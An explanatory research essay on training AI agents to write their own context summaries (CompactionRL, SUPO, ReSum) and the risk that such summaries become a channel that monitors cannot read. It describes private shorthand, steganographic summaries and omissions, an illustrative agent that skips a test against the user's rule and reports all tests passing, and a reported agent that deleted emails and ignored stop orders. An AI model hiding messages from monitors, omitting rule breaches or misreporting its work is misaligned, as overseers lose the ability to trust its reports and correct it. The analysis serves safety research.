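# Reward-trained context summaries as a hard-to-monitor channel between AI instances

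## How an AI agent continues its work from a summary

Compaction lets an AI agent keep working after the record of its work has grown too long for the underlying model to process. The model writes a summary of what has happened so far, software removes most of the earlier record, and the model continues from the summary. Many developers just ask the model for these summaries, but some also now train the model to write them, using a score that depends only on whether the agent eventually completes its task. Such a score favours summaries that help the model continue, whether or not they are clear or complete to a person, although the people who supervise the agent may have to rely on the same text. The concern is that such training could turn the summary into a channel between one run of the model and the next that outsiders cannot properly read.

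### Tokens, context windows and instances

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, including the response it is writing. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own reasoning all take up space in the window.

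Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. A coding agent, for example, opens a file, edits it, runs tests, reads the results and decides what to do next. The software that runs this loop is called the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the model remembers nothing between calls, so the harness must resend the instructions, tool descriptions and past actions at every turn.

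An instance is one run of the model on one such body of text. Two instances can have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, and differ only in the text they receive. When the harness replaces a long history with a summary, a new instance in effect takes over the task. That instance can't use anything from the history that the new text omits, unless it can find the information again with its tools.

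Long tasks outgrow the context window because every step adds to the history. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes this in the company's coding agent, Pi. Each request contains the whole conversation so far, so requests grow until one exceeds the limit and the model rejects it. A bigger window only delays this. Models also recall information less accurately as their context fills, an effect known as context rot, so developers often compact the history long before the window is full.

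### One compaction, step by step

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to fix how the shop calculates refunds. A simplified version of the history follows.

1. The user asks the agent to make a failing test, `test_refund_rounding`, pass. The user sets two limits: do not edit the tests, and ask before touching the live payments database.
2. The agent runs the shop's 212 tests. One fails, because a refund of 2.675 comes out as 2.67 instead of 2.68.
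3. The agent opens `refunds.py` and finds that the code stores money in a number format that cannot represent 2.675 exactly. It switches the code to an exact format, `Decimal`, and rounds halves up.
4. The agent runs the tests again. The refund test passes, but `test_export_totals` now fails, because `export.py` cannot write `Decimal` values.
5. The agent marks `test_export_totals` as skipped, so that the next run shows no failures. This breaks the user's first limit.
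6. The agent opens `export.py` to look for a proper repair.
7. The agent searches the project for other code that depends on `export.py`.

In practice, file contents and test output would swell these seven steps to many thousands of tokens.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, a method for training agents that compact their own context, set out formally what happens next. They write the history after *t* turns as *h* = (*s*, *u*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ). Here *s* is the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, *u* is the user's request, and each turn *z* pairs one response from the agent with the result that came back. Compaction starts when the remaining space falls below a threshold:

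*C* − |*h*| < *T*

*C* is the number of tokens available and |*h*| is the length of the history. For the larger of the two models, *C* was 80,000 and *T* was 10,240, so compaction began at roughly 70,000 tokens. Other systems use different triggers. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens, and a newer option in Anthropic's *Compaction overview* lets the developer's application decide when to compact.

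Once the trigger fires, the harness appends a summary request to the history. The request that Li and colleagues use lists nine headings, including the user's explicit requests, errors and how the agent dealt with them, and pending tasks. Anthropic's default is a one-paragraph request for the state of the work, the next steps and anything learned, with a warning that the summary will replace the raw history.

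The instance that answers this request is the writer. In the shop example, a good summary might read:

> The goal is to make `test_refund_rounding` pass. The user said not to edit tests and to ask before touching the live payments database. `refunds.py` now uses `Decimal` and rounds halves up, and the refund test passes. `test_export_totals` fails because `export.py` cannot write `Decimal` values. I marked that test as skipped, which breaks the user's rule against editing tests. The next steps are to remove the skip, convert the amounts in `export.py`, and then run all 212 tests.

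The harness then removes steps 1 to 5 from the context, but they may still be stored elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a complete log of events outside the context window, and notes that compacted messages are recoverable only if someone has stored them.

Finally, the harness builds the new context. In the notation of Li and colleagues it is

*s* ⊕ resume(*S*) ⊕ (*z*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, *z*ₜ)

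where ⊕ joins texts end to end, *S* is the summary and "resume" is a fixed template that presents it as the record of an earlier conversation. The last term holds the *k* most recent turns, word for word. With their usual setting of *k* = 2, the context for the shop task consists of the system prompt, the summary and steps 6 and 7. Pi keeps more: about 20,000 tokens of recent messages, or roughly 5 to 20 turns.

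The user's request, *u*, no longer appears separately in this formula. Li and colleagues repeat the original task in the request for the summary, so the writer will probably pass it on, but the instance that continues the work, the reader, has only the writer's version. The reader repairs `export.py`, fills its own context and becomes the writer of the next summary. A detail lost at the first compaction will therefore be missing from the material for the second.

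The quality of the summary can determine whether the task succeeds. Li and colleagues used the same coding model throughout and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the success rate ranged from 49.0% with the weakest summarizer to 55.5% with the best.

### Prompted and trained summaries

A developer who relies only on a prompt controls the summary through the prompt's wording. Pi's prompt, for instance, describes the model as a summarization assistant and specifies sections for the goal, the progress and the key decisions. If the summaries leave out something important, the developer can read the prompt and change it.

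The alternative is to change the model's weights through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks and receives a numerical score, the reward, for each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing what to write or do next, given its current context. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final task succeeded, which in the shop example means whether the right tests pass at the end. Li and colleagues use this kind of reward and do not score the summary's quality separately, arguing that hand-made measures may miss the details that matter for continuing.

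The coding company Cursor trains its model Composer in a similar way. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, apply the final reward to every token the model produces in a chain of contexts, including the summaries. They compared the trained model with a carefully tuned prompt that was thousands of tokens long, had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and produced compacted contexts averaging more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than "Please summarize the conversation" and wrote about 1,000 tokens. Its instructions about what to keep are now in its weights instead of in a prompt that anyone could inspect.

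The summaries of Li and colleagues grew longer and more detailed as training went on, so training does not always shorten summaries. Trained summaries can also be readable. Cassano and Rush published one from a task of 170 turns, in which Composer reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. It is in terse but plain English, with headings, file paths and a list of unsolved problems for "the next assistant". This is a single example that the developer chose to publish, so it does not show what the other summaries look like.

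The distinction between prompting and training is also not sharp, because every model's writing habits come from some earlier training. Anthropic tested several Claude models with the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while the later Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic cites this as evidence that its models have become better at choosing what to remember, though the newer model may also be better at searching. Reward-trained summaries differ in that the success of the later work directly shapes their wording during training.

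By late 2026, this technique was in use outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues report that GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, was trained partly with their method. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) had already introduced the company's first model natively trained to work across several context windows by compaction, and described runs of more than 24 hours.

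### Three ways a summary can fail an overseer

Agents that run for a day produce more text than their users will read. Developers therefore use monitors, which are people or other models that read an agent's text and actions to detect misbehaviour. The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers, is one of the most useful things a monitor can read. At step 5 of the shop task, it might well contain the agent's reason for skipping the test. After compaction, a monitor that sees only the current context must rely on the summary for information about step 5. It can miss information that the summary omits or conveys in private shorthand or a hidden message.

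Private shorthand is wording that serves the reader but that an outsider cannot follow, or follows wrongly. In its obvious form, the example summary might shrink to this:

> rr ok via D-up. Lim: T–, L?. exp/D bad, et muted, unmute. Then cast@exp, 212.

A monitor would at least notice that it cannot understand this text. A change in the meaning of ordinary words is harder to spot. If the writer and reader of a summary have come to use "reviewed" to mean "skipped", a person who reads "`test_export_totals` has been reviewed" would find the sentence clear but wrongly conclude that the test had been reviewed. Researchers call both kinds of departure from ordinary usage language drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), a theoretical paper on the reasoning that models write before an answer, also allows for text that changes little on the surface while its interpretation moves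 away from the original meaning.

Shorthand works only if the reader can decode it. Decoding is easier for a co-trained reader, whose weights change along with the writer's, so the two can adapt to each other. A frozen reader, whose weights stay fixed during the writer's training, can use only the conventions it already has.

A hidden message is information carried by a text that looks as if it says only something else. The technical term is steganography. Here is a version of the summary that contains one:

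> The goal is to make `test_refund_rounding` pass. The user said not to edit tests and to ask before touching the live payments database. `refunds.py` now uses `Decimal`, and the refund test passes. The next step is to convert the amounts in `export.py`.

A writer and reader could share a convention in which listing files out of alphabetical order means "one test is switched off, leave it off". Every sentence above would still be true in its ordinary sense, and the order of two file names would carry the extra message. The ordinary meaning would hide that message, whereas in the case of "reviewed" a new meaning had replaced the ordinary one.

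Omission needs no code at all. The summary leaves out something that the reader or an overseer would need:

> Goal: make `test_refund_rounding` pass. Done: `refunds.py` now uses `Decimal` and rounds halves up. The refund test passes. Next: look over `export.py` and finish.

Nothing in this text is false, but the reader does not learn that it must ask before touching the live database, and the user does not learn that the agent disabled a test.

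Of the three failures, only the hidden message requires concealment. Shorthand can arise because it is brief and the reader can still follow it, and an omission can result from carelessness. Either can do harm even if the model has nothing resembling an intention to deceive.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, described what appears to be a real case of an instruction being lost in compaction. Yue had asked an agent built with OpenClaw, a tool for running autonomous assistants, to suggest emails to archive or delete but to take no action until told to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, Fortune (2026) reported. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog. The agent began deleting emails and ignored repeated orders to stop.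 AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the explanation to Yue's report, so the evidence that compaction played a role is Yue's account. Losing the original instruction would also not explain why the agent ignored the later orders to stop.

### Other routes across the boundary

The reader receives more than the summary. It usually gets the most recent turns word for word, and steps 6 and 7 would show it the contents of `export.py` whatever the summary contained. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also reloads the five files it used most recently. Composer's harness passes on the state of the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. OpenAI can also carry over tool definitions, inside an encrypted compaction item that is not meant for people to read.

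Files can carry more information than the other routes. An agent can keep a notes file or a memory folder and consult it after compaction. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns a model with a memory tool to save content before compaction, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. The work itself also persists. In the shop example, the skip marker is still in the test file, where a careful reader or a monitor that compares file versions could find it even if the summary left it out. But a monitor that checks only summaries would miss a message left in a code comment.

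How much information the agent gets from the summary rather than from these other routes depends on the system. When Li and colleagues removed all the recent turns (*k* = 0), their trained model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell only slightly, from 66.4% to 66.0%. They take this as a sign that the summaries held most of what the reader needed. However, the reader could still open the edited files, and the experiment did not separate the files' contribution from the summary's.

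## How task reward trains the summary

Li and colleagues found that a better summarizer can raise an agent's success rate, so their training method, CompactionRL, aims to make the agent's own model better at writing summaries. CompactionRL's outcome reward does not specify what a better summary would contain.

### The training loop

Training repeats the following cycle. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

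1. The model receives a task and works on it with its tools, while the harness keeps count of the tokens.
2. When the space left in the context falls below the threshold, the harness asks for a summary and the model writes one.
3. The same model carries on from the summary and the latest turns. Li and colleagues allow up to three compactions, so a model with 80,000 tokens per context can use up to 320,000 in one rollout.
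4. When the agent stops, a program checks the work and returns one reward, *R*. In the simplest case *R* is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. The training software cuts the rollout at each compaction. Two compactions, for example, give three stretches of execution, in which the model works on the task, and two summaries. All five parts share the same *R*.
6. For every token the model wrote, the software calculates how far to raise or lower its probability, and then updates the weights.

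The next cycle starts with the updated model, which now writes and reads summaries slightly differently. Li and colleagues ran 100 of these updates on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, in 23 hours on 64 GPUs. They ran 180 updates on GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters, in 15 hours.

### How one reward reaches every token

A single reward at the end of a rollout does not show how much each of the model's many thousands of tokens contributed to it. Working this out is the credit assignment problem. Summaries make it harder because a summary has its effect only in a later context.

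CompactionRL uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains a second model, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic reads the text so far and predicts the final reward. An overlapping team, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set out the calculation on which CompactionRL builds. It starts with a quantity for each token *t*:

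*δ*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ

Here, *r*ₜ is the reward at that token, which is zero except at the end. *V*ₜ is the critic's prediction before the token, and *V*ₜ₊₁ is its prediction after it. The discount factor *γ* can make later rewards count for less, but Li and colleagues set it to 1, so it has no effect. For most tokens, *δ*ₜ is therefore the change in predicted success after the model wrote that token.

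The token's advantage adds up this change and the later ones, with decreasing weight:

*Â*ₜ = *δ*ₜ + (*γλ*)*δ*ₜ₊₁ + (*γλ*)²*δ*ₜ₊₂ + …

Training makes the token more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly later changes stop counting toward an earlier token. Li and colleagues use *λ* = 1 − 1/(*αl*), where *l* is a length in tokens and *α* is 1.5, so that credit reaches further back in longer texts. The sum excludes file contents and test output. Because the model did not write them, Hou and colleagues connect the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next.

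Compaction breaks this chain. The software calculates advantages within one segment at a time, with *R* placed at the segment's end. Without a correction, an early summary would receive credit as if the task had finished right after it. CompactionRL therefore multiplies the advantages in each segment by a further factor:

*Â*′ₜ = (*γλ*)ᴺ *Â*ₜ

*N* is the number of tokens in all later segments. Suppose the model writes 30,000 tokens in three equal segments, and *l* is this total. Then *λ* is 1 − 1/45,000, and the factor is about 0.64 for the first segment, 0.80 for the second and 1 for the last. Training therefore adjusts an early summary less than a late one. Li and colleagues describe the correction as an approximation. One reason is that it also shrinks the changes in prediction inside the segment, which an exact calculation over the whole rollout would leave at full size.

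The last step combines the tokens into one number, the loss, which training tries to reduce. Leaving out some technical limits, it is

loss = −(1/*M*) Σ *Â*′ₜ log *π*(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

where *π*(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ) is the probability that the policy assigns to token *y*ₜ in its context *c*ₜ, and *M* is the number of tokens the model wrote in the whole batch. Li and colleagues call this token-level normalization. The alternative is to take an average within each segment first. A segment of 500 tokens would then weigh as much as one of 10,000, and each of its tokens would count 20 times as much.

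### An example with four rollouts

The arithmetic is easier to follow in SUPO, an earlier method that has no critic. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, run a group of rollouts on the same task and compare each reward with the group's average:

*Â* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation

Every token in a rollout, whether in an action or a summary, gets that rollout's *Â*.

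Take the history of the online shop, in which the agent has repaired the refund code but has also skipped `test_export_totals` against the user's instructions. Suppose that four rollouts continue from this one history. Two use summary A:

> `refunds.py` now uses `Decimal`, and the refund test passes. I marked `test_export_totals` as skipped, which breaks the user's rule. Remove the skip and convert the amounts in `export.py`.

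The other two use summary B:

> `refunds.py` now uses `Decimal`, and the refund test passes. All 212 tests pass. Look over `export.py` and finish.

Summary B is false, because one of the 212 tests did not run. In rollout 1, the reader of summary A removes the skip and repairs `export.py`. In rollout 2, it removes the skip but makes a mistake in the repair, so the test fails. In rollouts 3 and 4, the readers of summary B look over the file and stop, leaving the test skipped.

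The rewards depend on the program that checks the work. A lenient checker gives a reward of 1 if no test fails in the final run, even if some tests were skipped. A strict checker re-enables any skipped tests before running them.

| Rollout | Summary | Lenient *R* | Lenient *Â* | Strict *R* | Strict *Â* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | A | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
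| 3 | B | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | B | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the lenient checker, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantages of the two copies of summary A sum to −1.15, and those of the two copies of summary B sum to +1.15. Both summaries open with the same sentence, where the four contributions cancel out because advantages within a group always sum to zero. After that sentence, the update makes "All 212 tests pass" more likely and "I marked `test_export_totals` as skipped" less likely. The strict checker reverses the signs, so the update makes the honest summary more likely than before and the false one less likely.

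Using a critic would give the same result. Under the lenient checker, a well-trained critic would predict 0.75 before the summaries diverge, 0.5 once the model has admitted the skip, and 1 once it has written that all tests pass. So *δ* is −0.25 for the admission and +0.25 for the false claim. The critic learns only to match *R*, so its predictions add no other standard.

*R* is the only assessment of the work in either calculation. Everything else is a probability, a length, an average of rewards or a prediction of the reward. No term measures whether the summary is true, complete or readable by a person. If the writer had put summary A into private shorthand and the reader had decoded it correctly, the rewards and advantages would have been the same.

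Li and colleagues say they use no separate quality score because it may miss important details. This is a sensible argument about what the summary's reader needs, but it does not address details that an overseer may also need and that do nothing for the task, such as the fact that the agent broke a rule.

Real training is messier than the example. Lu and colleagues start all eight rollouts in a group from the task itself, so their histories already differ by the first compaction, and few summaries will be identical. A good summary is also penalised along with the rest of the rollout if the reader blunders later. It takes many rollouts for the reward to favour wording that tends to come before success.

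### Training the writer, the reader or both

SUPO and CompactionRL both train one model that fills both roles, as Cursor does with Composer, so the reader is co-trained.

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for web search agents first released in 2025, uses one model to search and another to write the summaries. Wu and colleagues first trained the summary model, which has 30 billion parameters, to imitate more than 9,000 summaries written by a larger model. They do not update it during reinforcement learning. The search agent receives the question and the summary together as a new prompt. Its reward is 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and all segments of a rollout share the same advantage. Because the summary is part of the agent's input, training does not apply the reward to the summary's tokens.

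| Method | Writer of the summary | Weights that the reward changes | Advantage of a summary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPO | The agent's own model | Writer and reader, which are one model | The same as for every token in the rollout |
| ReSum | A separate, frozen model | Reader only | None |
| CompactionRL | The agent's own model | Writer and reader, which are one model | Its own value, with help from a critic |

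In ReSum, the model that writes the summaries is frozen, so only the agent that reads them can adapt. This makes it harder for the two to develop a shared code. The agent could still influence the summaries, because it produces much of the history that the frozen model summarizes. Wu and colleagues want the agent to collect information that leads to good summaries, but it could in principle also learn to phrase its notes so that particular wording survives.

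ReSum also worked without a trained writer-reader pair. Across three web search benchmarks, using summaries without training the reader improved performance by an average of 4.5% over keeping the whole history, and training the reader added another 8.2%. Developers can therefore get some of the benefit of compaction without rewarding the text of the summary.

The gains from SUPO are larger, but they combine the effect of the method with the effect of more context. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, Lu and colleagues raised accuracy to 53.0%, against 39.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but the SUPO agent could use three contexts of 64,000 tokens and the ordinary agent only one. *Beyond the Context Window*, a later version of the work by Lu, Sun and colleagues, reports 55.0% against 48.0% on SWE-bench Verified, with ten contexts against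 one. CodeGym, a set of artificial problems that the agent must solve by calling functions, provides a fairer comparison. Both agents could use 32,000 tokens in total, SUPO in eight short contexts and the ordinary agent in a single long one. SUPO reached 47.7% and the ordinary method 44.5%, a difference of 4 problems out of 128.

SUPO also excludes from the training update any rollout that runs out of steps or summaries before reaching an answer. Such a rollout scores 0, and training on that score would discourage every summary in it, including the good ones. When Lu and colleagues left these rollouts in, the agent increasingly finished within a single context, and its success rate in rollouts that did contain a summary fell to zero. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus after training was 44.0%, compared with 53.0% when they were excluded. An outcome reward can therefore teach a model to avoid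 summarizing if summaries tend to appear in the longest and hardest attempts.

### CompactionRL's results

Li and colleagues tested their method on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over repeated runs.

| Training | Compaction during the test | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
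|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | No | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None beyond the starting model | Yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | No | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | Yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, loss on summary tokens masked | Yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
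| CompactionRL | Yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

CompactionRL has the highest score in every column. Compared with the starting models under compaction, it raised the two models' scores by 5.5 and 6.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 6.7 and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench. Ordinary reinforcement learning prepared the models less reliably for working with summaries. After it, the smaller model did worse with compaction than without it on both benchmarks, while the larger model did better.

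The masked version is the most informative row on what rewarding the summary adds. In this version the model still writes summaries and learns to act on them, but the software leaves the summary tokens out of the loss. On SWE-bench Verified, masking kept 4.0 of the 5.5 points gained by the smaller model and 4.7 of the 6.6 gained by the larger one. The remaining differences of 1.5 and 1.9 points are about as large as the variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench, the masked version was little or no better than the starting model, and nearly all of the gain came with the reward on summary tokens. The effect was clearest for the smaller model, which went from 12.4 to 20.2%.

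Masked summaries can still change during training, because the same weights produce the agent's summaries and its actions, and an update meant to improve the actions can affect both. In the masked version, summaries did become shorter as training went on. The experiment therefore compares summaries that the reward shaped directly with summaries that changed as a side effect. To hold the summaries constant, Li and colleagues would have needed a separate writer with frozen weights, as in ReSum.

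They also removed parts of the method one at a time from the larger model. Without the correction across segments, its scores fell to 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 22.5% on Terminal-Bench. Without token-level normalization, they fell to 60.0% and 21.3%, almost exactly where the model had started, so the way the software divides credit matters about as much as training on summaries at all.

Li and colleagues also ran SUPO on the same model, and it scored lower than CompactionRL. It reached 61.8% and 21.3% with the same 1,405 prompts and slightly more computing time. They attribute CompactionRL's lead to the critic, which can assign different credit to different tokens. A team may tune a rival's method less well than its own, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

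Other researchers assign credit through the text that the agent carries forward. *Self-Credit: Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon Agentic RL via Intra-group Rescaling* (2026) has the model cite the decisive turns in its summary, then uses the citations to change those turns' share of the credit. *ECHO* (2026) replaces the free-form summary with the latest three turns and up to eight earlier ones that the agent chooses to remember. The chosen turns receive credit in successful rollouts. Both designs link the carried text to particular events, which an auditor might find useful. They also let the model's choice of citations or turns influence its own training.

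Li and colleagues also compared compaction with a longer context. They trained the larger model without compaction in a 160,000-token window, and it solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in a window of that size. The CompactionRL model solved 66.4% with its summaries but only 61.8% in a single 160,000-token window, so it had become better at working from its own summaries than from an uncut history. The summaries had an advantage in this test, because four contexts of 80,000 tokens allow twice as much text in total as the single window, but the result gives developers a practical reason to choose compaction. The developers of GLM-5.2 used CompactionRL alongside the single-rollout method of Hou and colleagues.

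### How the summaries changed

The larger model's summaries probably grew during training because CompactionRL's reward has no length penalty and a longer summary can spare the reader from repeating work. The trained agent also needed fewer compactions and tool calls than the starting model or the masked version.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the summaries were accurate. They gave Claude Opus 5 the history, the summary and the work that followed, and asked it to score five qualities from 0 to 5. The 79 cases came from tasks in which either CompactionRL or the model trained without compaction had compacted at least once.

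| Quality | Trained without compaction | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the task's requirements and limits | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Describes the current state correctly | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Keeps failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Gives valid next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Helps the reader to continue | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Average | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The average rose by 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement is probably real but could be tiny. The share of scores from 0 to 2 fell from 22.2% to 11.9%. In tasks where both models compacted, CompactionRL succeeded in 38.10% and the other model in 28.57%. Those percentages match 8 and 6 successes out of 21 tasks, or a small multiple of these numbers, so they add little evidence.

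This is evidence that an outcome reward can make summaries more faithful, at least where the reader needs the facts to succeed. The record of requirements improved most, and an agent that forgets the requirements will usually fail the tests. The record of failures, which an overseer would often want to see, improved by only 0.10. The judge did not score readability or look for hidden messages. The comparison also leaves out the masked version, so it cannot separate the effect of rewarding the summaries from the effect of practising with them.

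Some of the weaker summaries in the study had faults much like those in the shop example. They gave the wrong cause for a failed test, presented a temporary debugging change as the final solution, or described the work as complete because the tests passed, even though the work still broke an explicit requirement.

A summary can be useful without being fully accurate, as a pair of summaries published by Lu and colleagues shows. In one CodeGym problem, the agent is given a list of 13 students' heights and must count the pairs in which the later student is taller. Before training, the summary gave the running count, 28, but not which pairs the agent had already compared, so the reader could not tell where to resume. After training, it contained a count of 41, a statement that the agent had covered all pairs up to (4,6), and an instruction to continue from (5,7). If the agent works through the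 pairs in order, the count is 38 after (4,6) and reaches 41 only after (5,6), just before (5,7). The count and the instruction were therefore consistent, but the statement about which pairs had been covered was wrong. The error did no harm as long as the reader followed the instruction, so the reward gave the model little incentive to correct it.

The training objective also does not keep the summary's wording close to ordinary language. Developers often add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Li and colleagues set this penalty to zero, and Lu and colleagues leave it out. The algorithms do limit individual updates. In the coding experiments of Hou and colleagues, a token stopped contributing to the update once its probability had fallen below a fifth of its value during the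 rollout or risen above four times that value. But these limits are relative to the model that produced the rollout, not the original model, so small changes can add up over many updates. The summaries from CompactionRL's larger model were still clear enough for another model to grade, but that model went through only 100 updates, while Hou and colleagues trained for about a thousand. Its results are therefore weak evidence about much longer training.

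## When trained summaries depart from ordinary language

If the writer of a summary changes its wording and the reader's interpretation changes to match, the agent takes the same actions and earns the same outcome reward. This is the simplest reason to expect reward-trained summaries to drift away from ordinary language, but it means only that the outcome reward doesn't penalize drift. Whether drift happens depends on the reader, the pressure to be brief and what else the training rewards.

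### A code that earns the same reward

Let *W*(*S* | *h*) be the probability that the writer produces summary *S* from history *h*, and let *ρ*(*a* | *S*) be the probability that the reader then takes the series of actions *a*. Leaving aside the recent turns that the reader also receives, the expected reward is

*J*(*W*, *ρ*) = Σ *W*(*S* | *h*) *ρ*(*a* | *S*) *R*(*a*)

where the sum runs over all possible summaries and actions. Now take any code *f* that turns each summary into another text and that a decoder can reverse exactly. A new writer, *W*_f, composes *S* as before but writes down *f*(*S*). A new reader, *ρ*_f, decodes this back to *S* and acts as before. Every term in the sum keeps its value, so

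*J*(*W*_f, *ρ*_f) = *J*(*W*, *ρ*)

Suppose *f* swaps "reviewed" and "skipped". In the online shop example, the writer now reports that it marked `test_export_totals` as "reviewed". The reader takes this to mean that the test is switched off, switches it back on and repairs `export.py`. The tests pass and the reward is 1, although a person would misread the summary. The same holds for any other reversible code, so English and a vast number of private languages get the same reward.

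Equal scores do not push a model from English toward one of those languages. Suppose that the writer uses the swapped meanings with probability *p*, the reader uses them with probability *q*, and the task succeeds only if the two agree. The chance of success is then

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

At the start both use English, so *p* and *q* are 0 and success is certain. If only the writer starts to swap the words, and does so a tenth of the time, the probability of success falls to 0.9. Training therefore pushes the writer back toward English as long as the reader uses the swapped meanings less than half the time, and a sudden change of code has to overcome this pressure.

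Gradual changes in language face a much lower barrier than sudden ones. The writer can shorten a phrase if the reader can still guess its meaning from context. Training then adapts the reader's weights to the shorter phrase, which makes a further cut safer. Words that don't affect the reader's actions can change freely, because misreading them does not lower the reward.

CompactionRL, SUPO and Composer each use one model to both write and read summaries, so a single update can move *p* and *q* together. This makes coordinated change easier, but it also ties the summaries to the model's other uses of language, because the same weights have to interpret test output and user requests, in which "skipped" keeps its usual meaning. The model could learn to apply a code only to text that the harness presents as a summary, but it would have to learn that distinction in addition to the code.

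With a frozen reader, *q* stays at 0 and the chance of success is 1 − *p*, so every use of the swapped meaning lowers the reward, however long training lasts. More generally, a new code leaves the reward unchanged only if the frozen reader already responds to *f*(*S*) as it would to *S*. The writer can still use any wording the reader understands, including much that people don't understand.

### What a frozen reader can already decode

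Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress documents without keeping them readable to people. They did no training and used prompts that encouraged symbols, emojis, abbreviations and words from several languages. At 27.9% of the original length, the compressed text kept 99.5% of the meaning by their measure. It was also very unlike normal prose. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, was 176.6 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 9.6 for the original passages and 11.3 for ordinary summaries.

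University students answered questions about ten passages less accurately when they read the compressed text than when they read the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate with both. Models could often read one another's compressed text, but how well depended on the pair. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long documents, Claude kept 99.5% of its normal accuracy when it read text that GPT-5.4 had compressed, while DeepSeek kept only 73.8% when it read text that Kimi had compressed.

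A frozen reader therefore rules out a newly invented code but not dense multilingual shorthand. However, Zhu and colleagues told the models to give up readability, so their results show what models can write and read but not that training leads to such shorthand.

Two experiments that trained a writer for a frozen reader ended with more ordinary text. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, trained a summarizer for a separate model, the solver, that works on mathematics problems and puzzles. Their reward, Delta-KL, does not depend on whether the final answer is right. They first record how the solver continues from its full reasoning. For each token *y*ᵢ of that continuation, they then compute

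Δᵢ = log *π*(*y*ᵢ | summary) − log *π*(*y*ᵢ | full reasoning)

where *π* is the frozen solver, which also receives the question, the latest reasoning and the earlier tokens of the continuation. A negative value means that the solver finds its own next step less likely when it has only the summary. The reward penalises these losses, with more weight on the tokens that the solver could not have predicted from the last stretch of reasoning alone.

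After 80 updates, the summaries kept more of the facts in the source. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the share they kept rose from 33% to 57%. The share of statements that were wrong or unsupported fell from 12.3% to 2.4%. Cao and Xie measured both with fixed programs, which can find a fact only if the summary states it in a recognisable form. A private code would probably have lowered the share of facts found, so the rise is indirect evidence that the language stayed ordinary.

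*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz et al., 2026) trained summarizers for a frozen reader that answered questions about scientific papers. One comparison model received only the task reward. GPT-4.1, from a different developer than the summarizer, split that model's final summaries into separate claims and judged that the source supported 98.4% of them, so an outside model could evidently follow the text.

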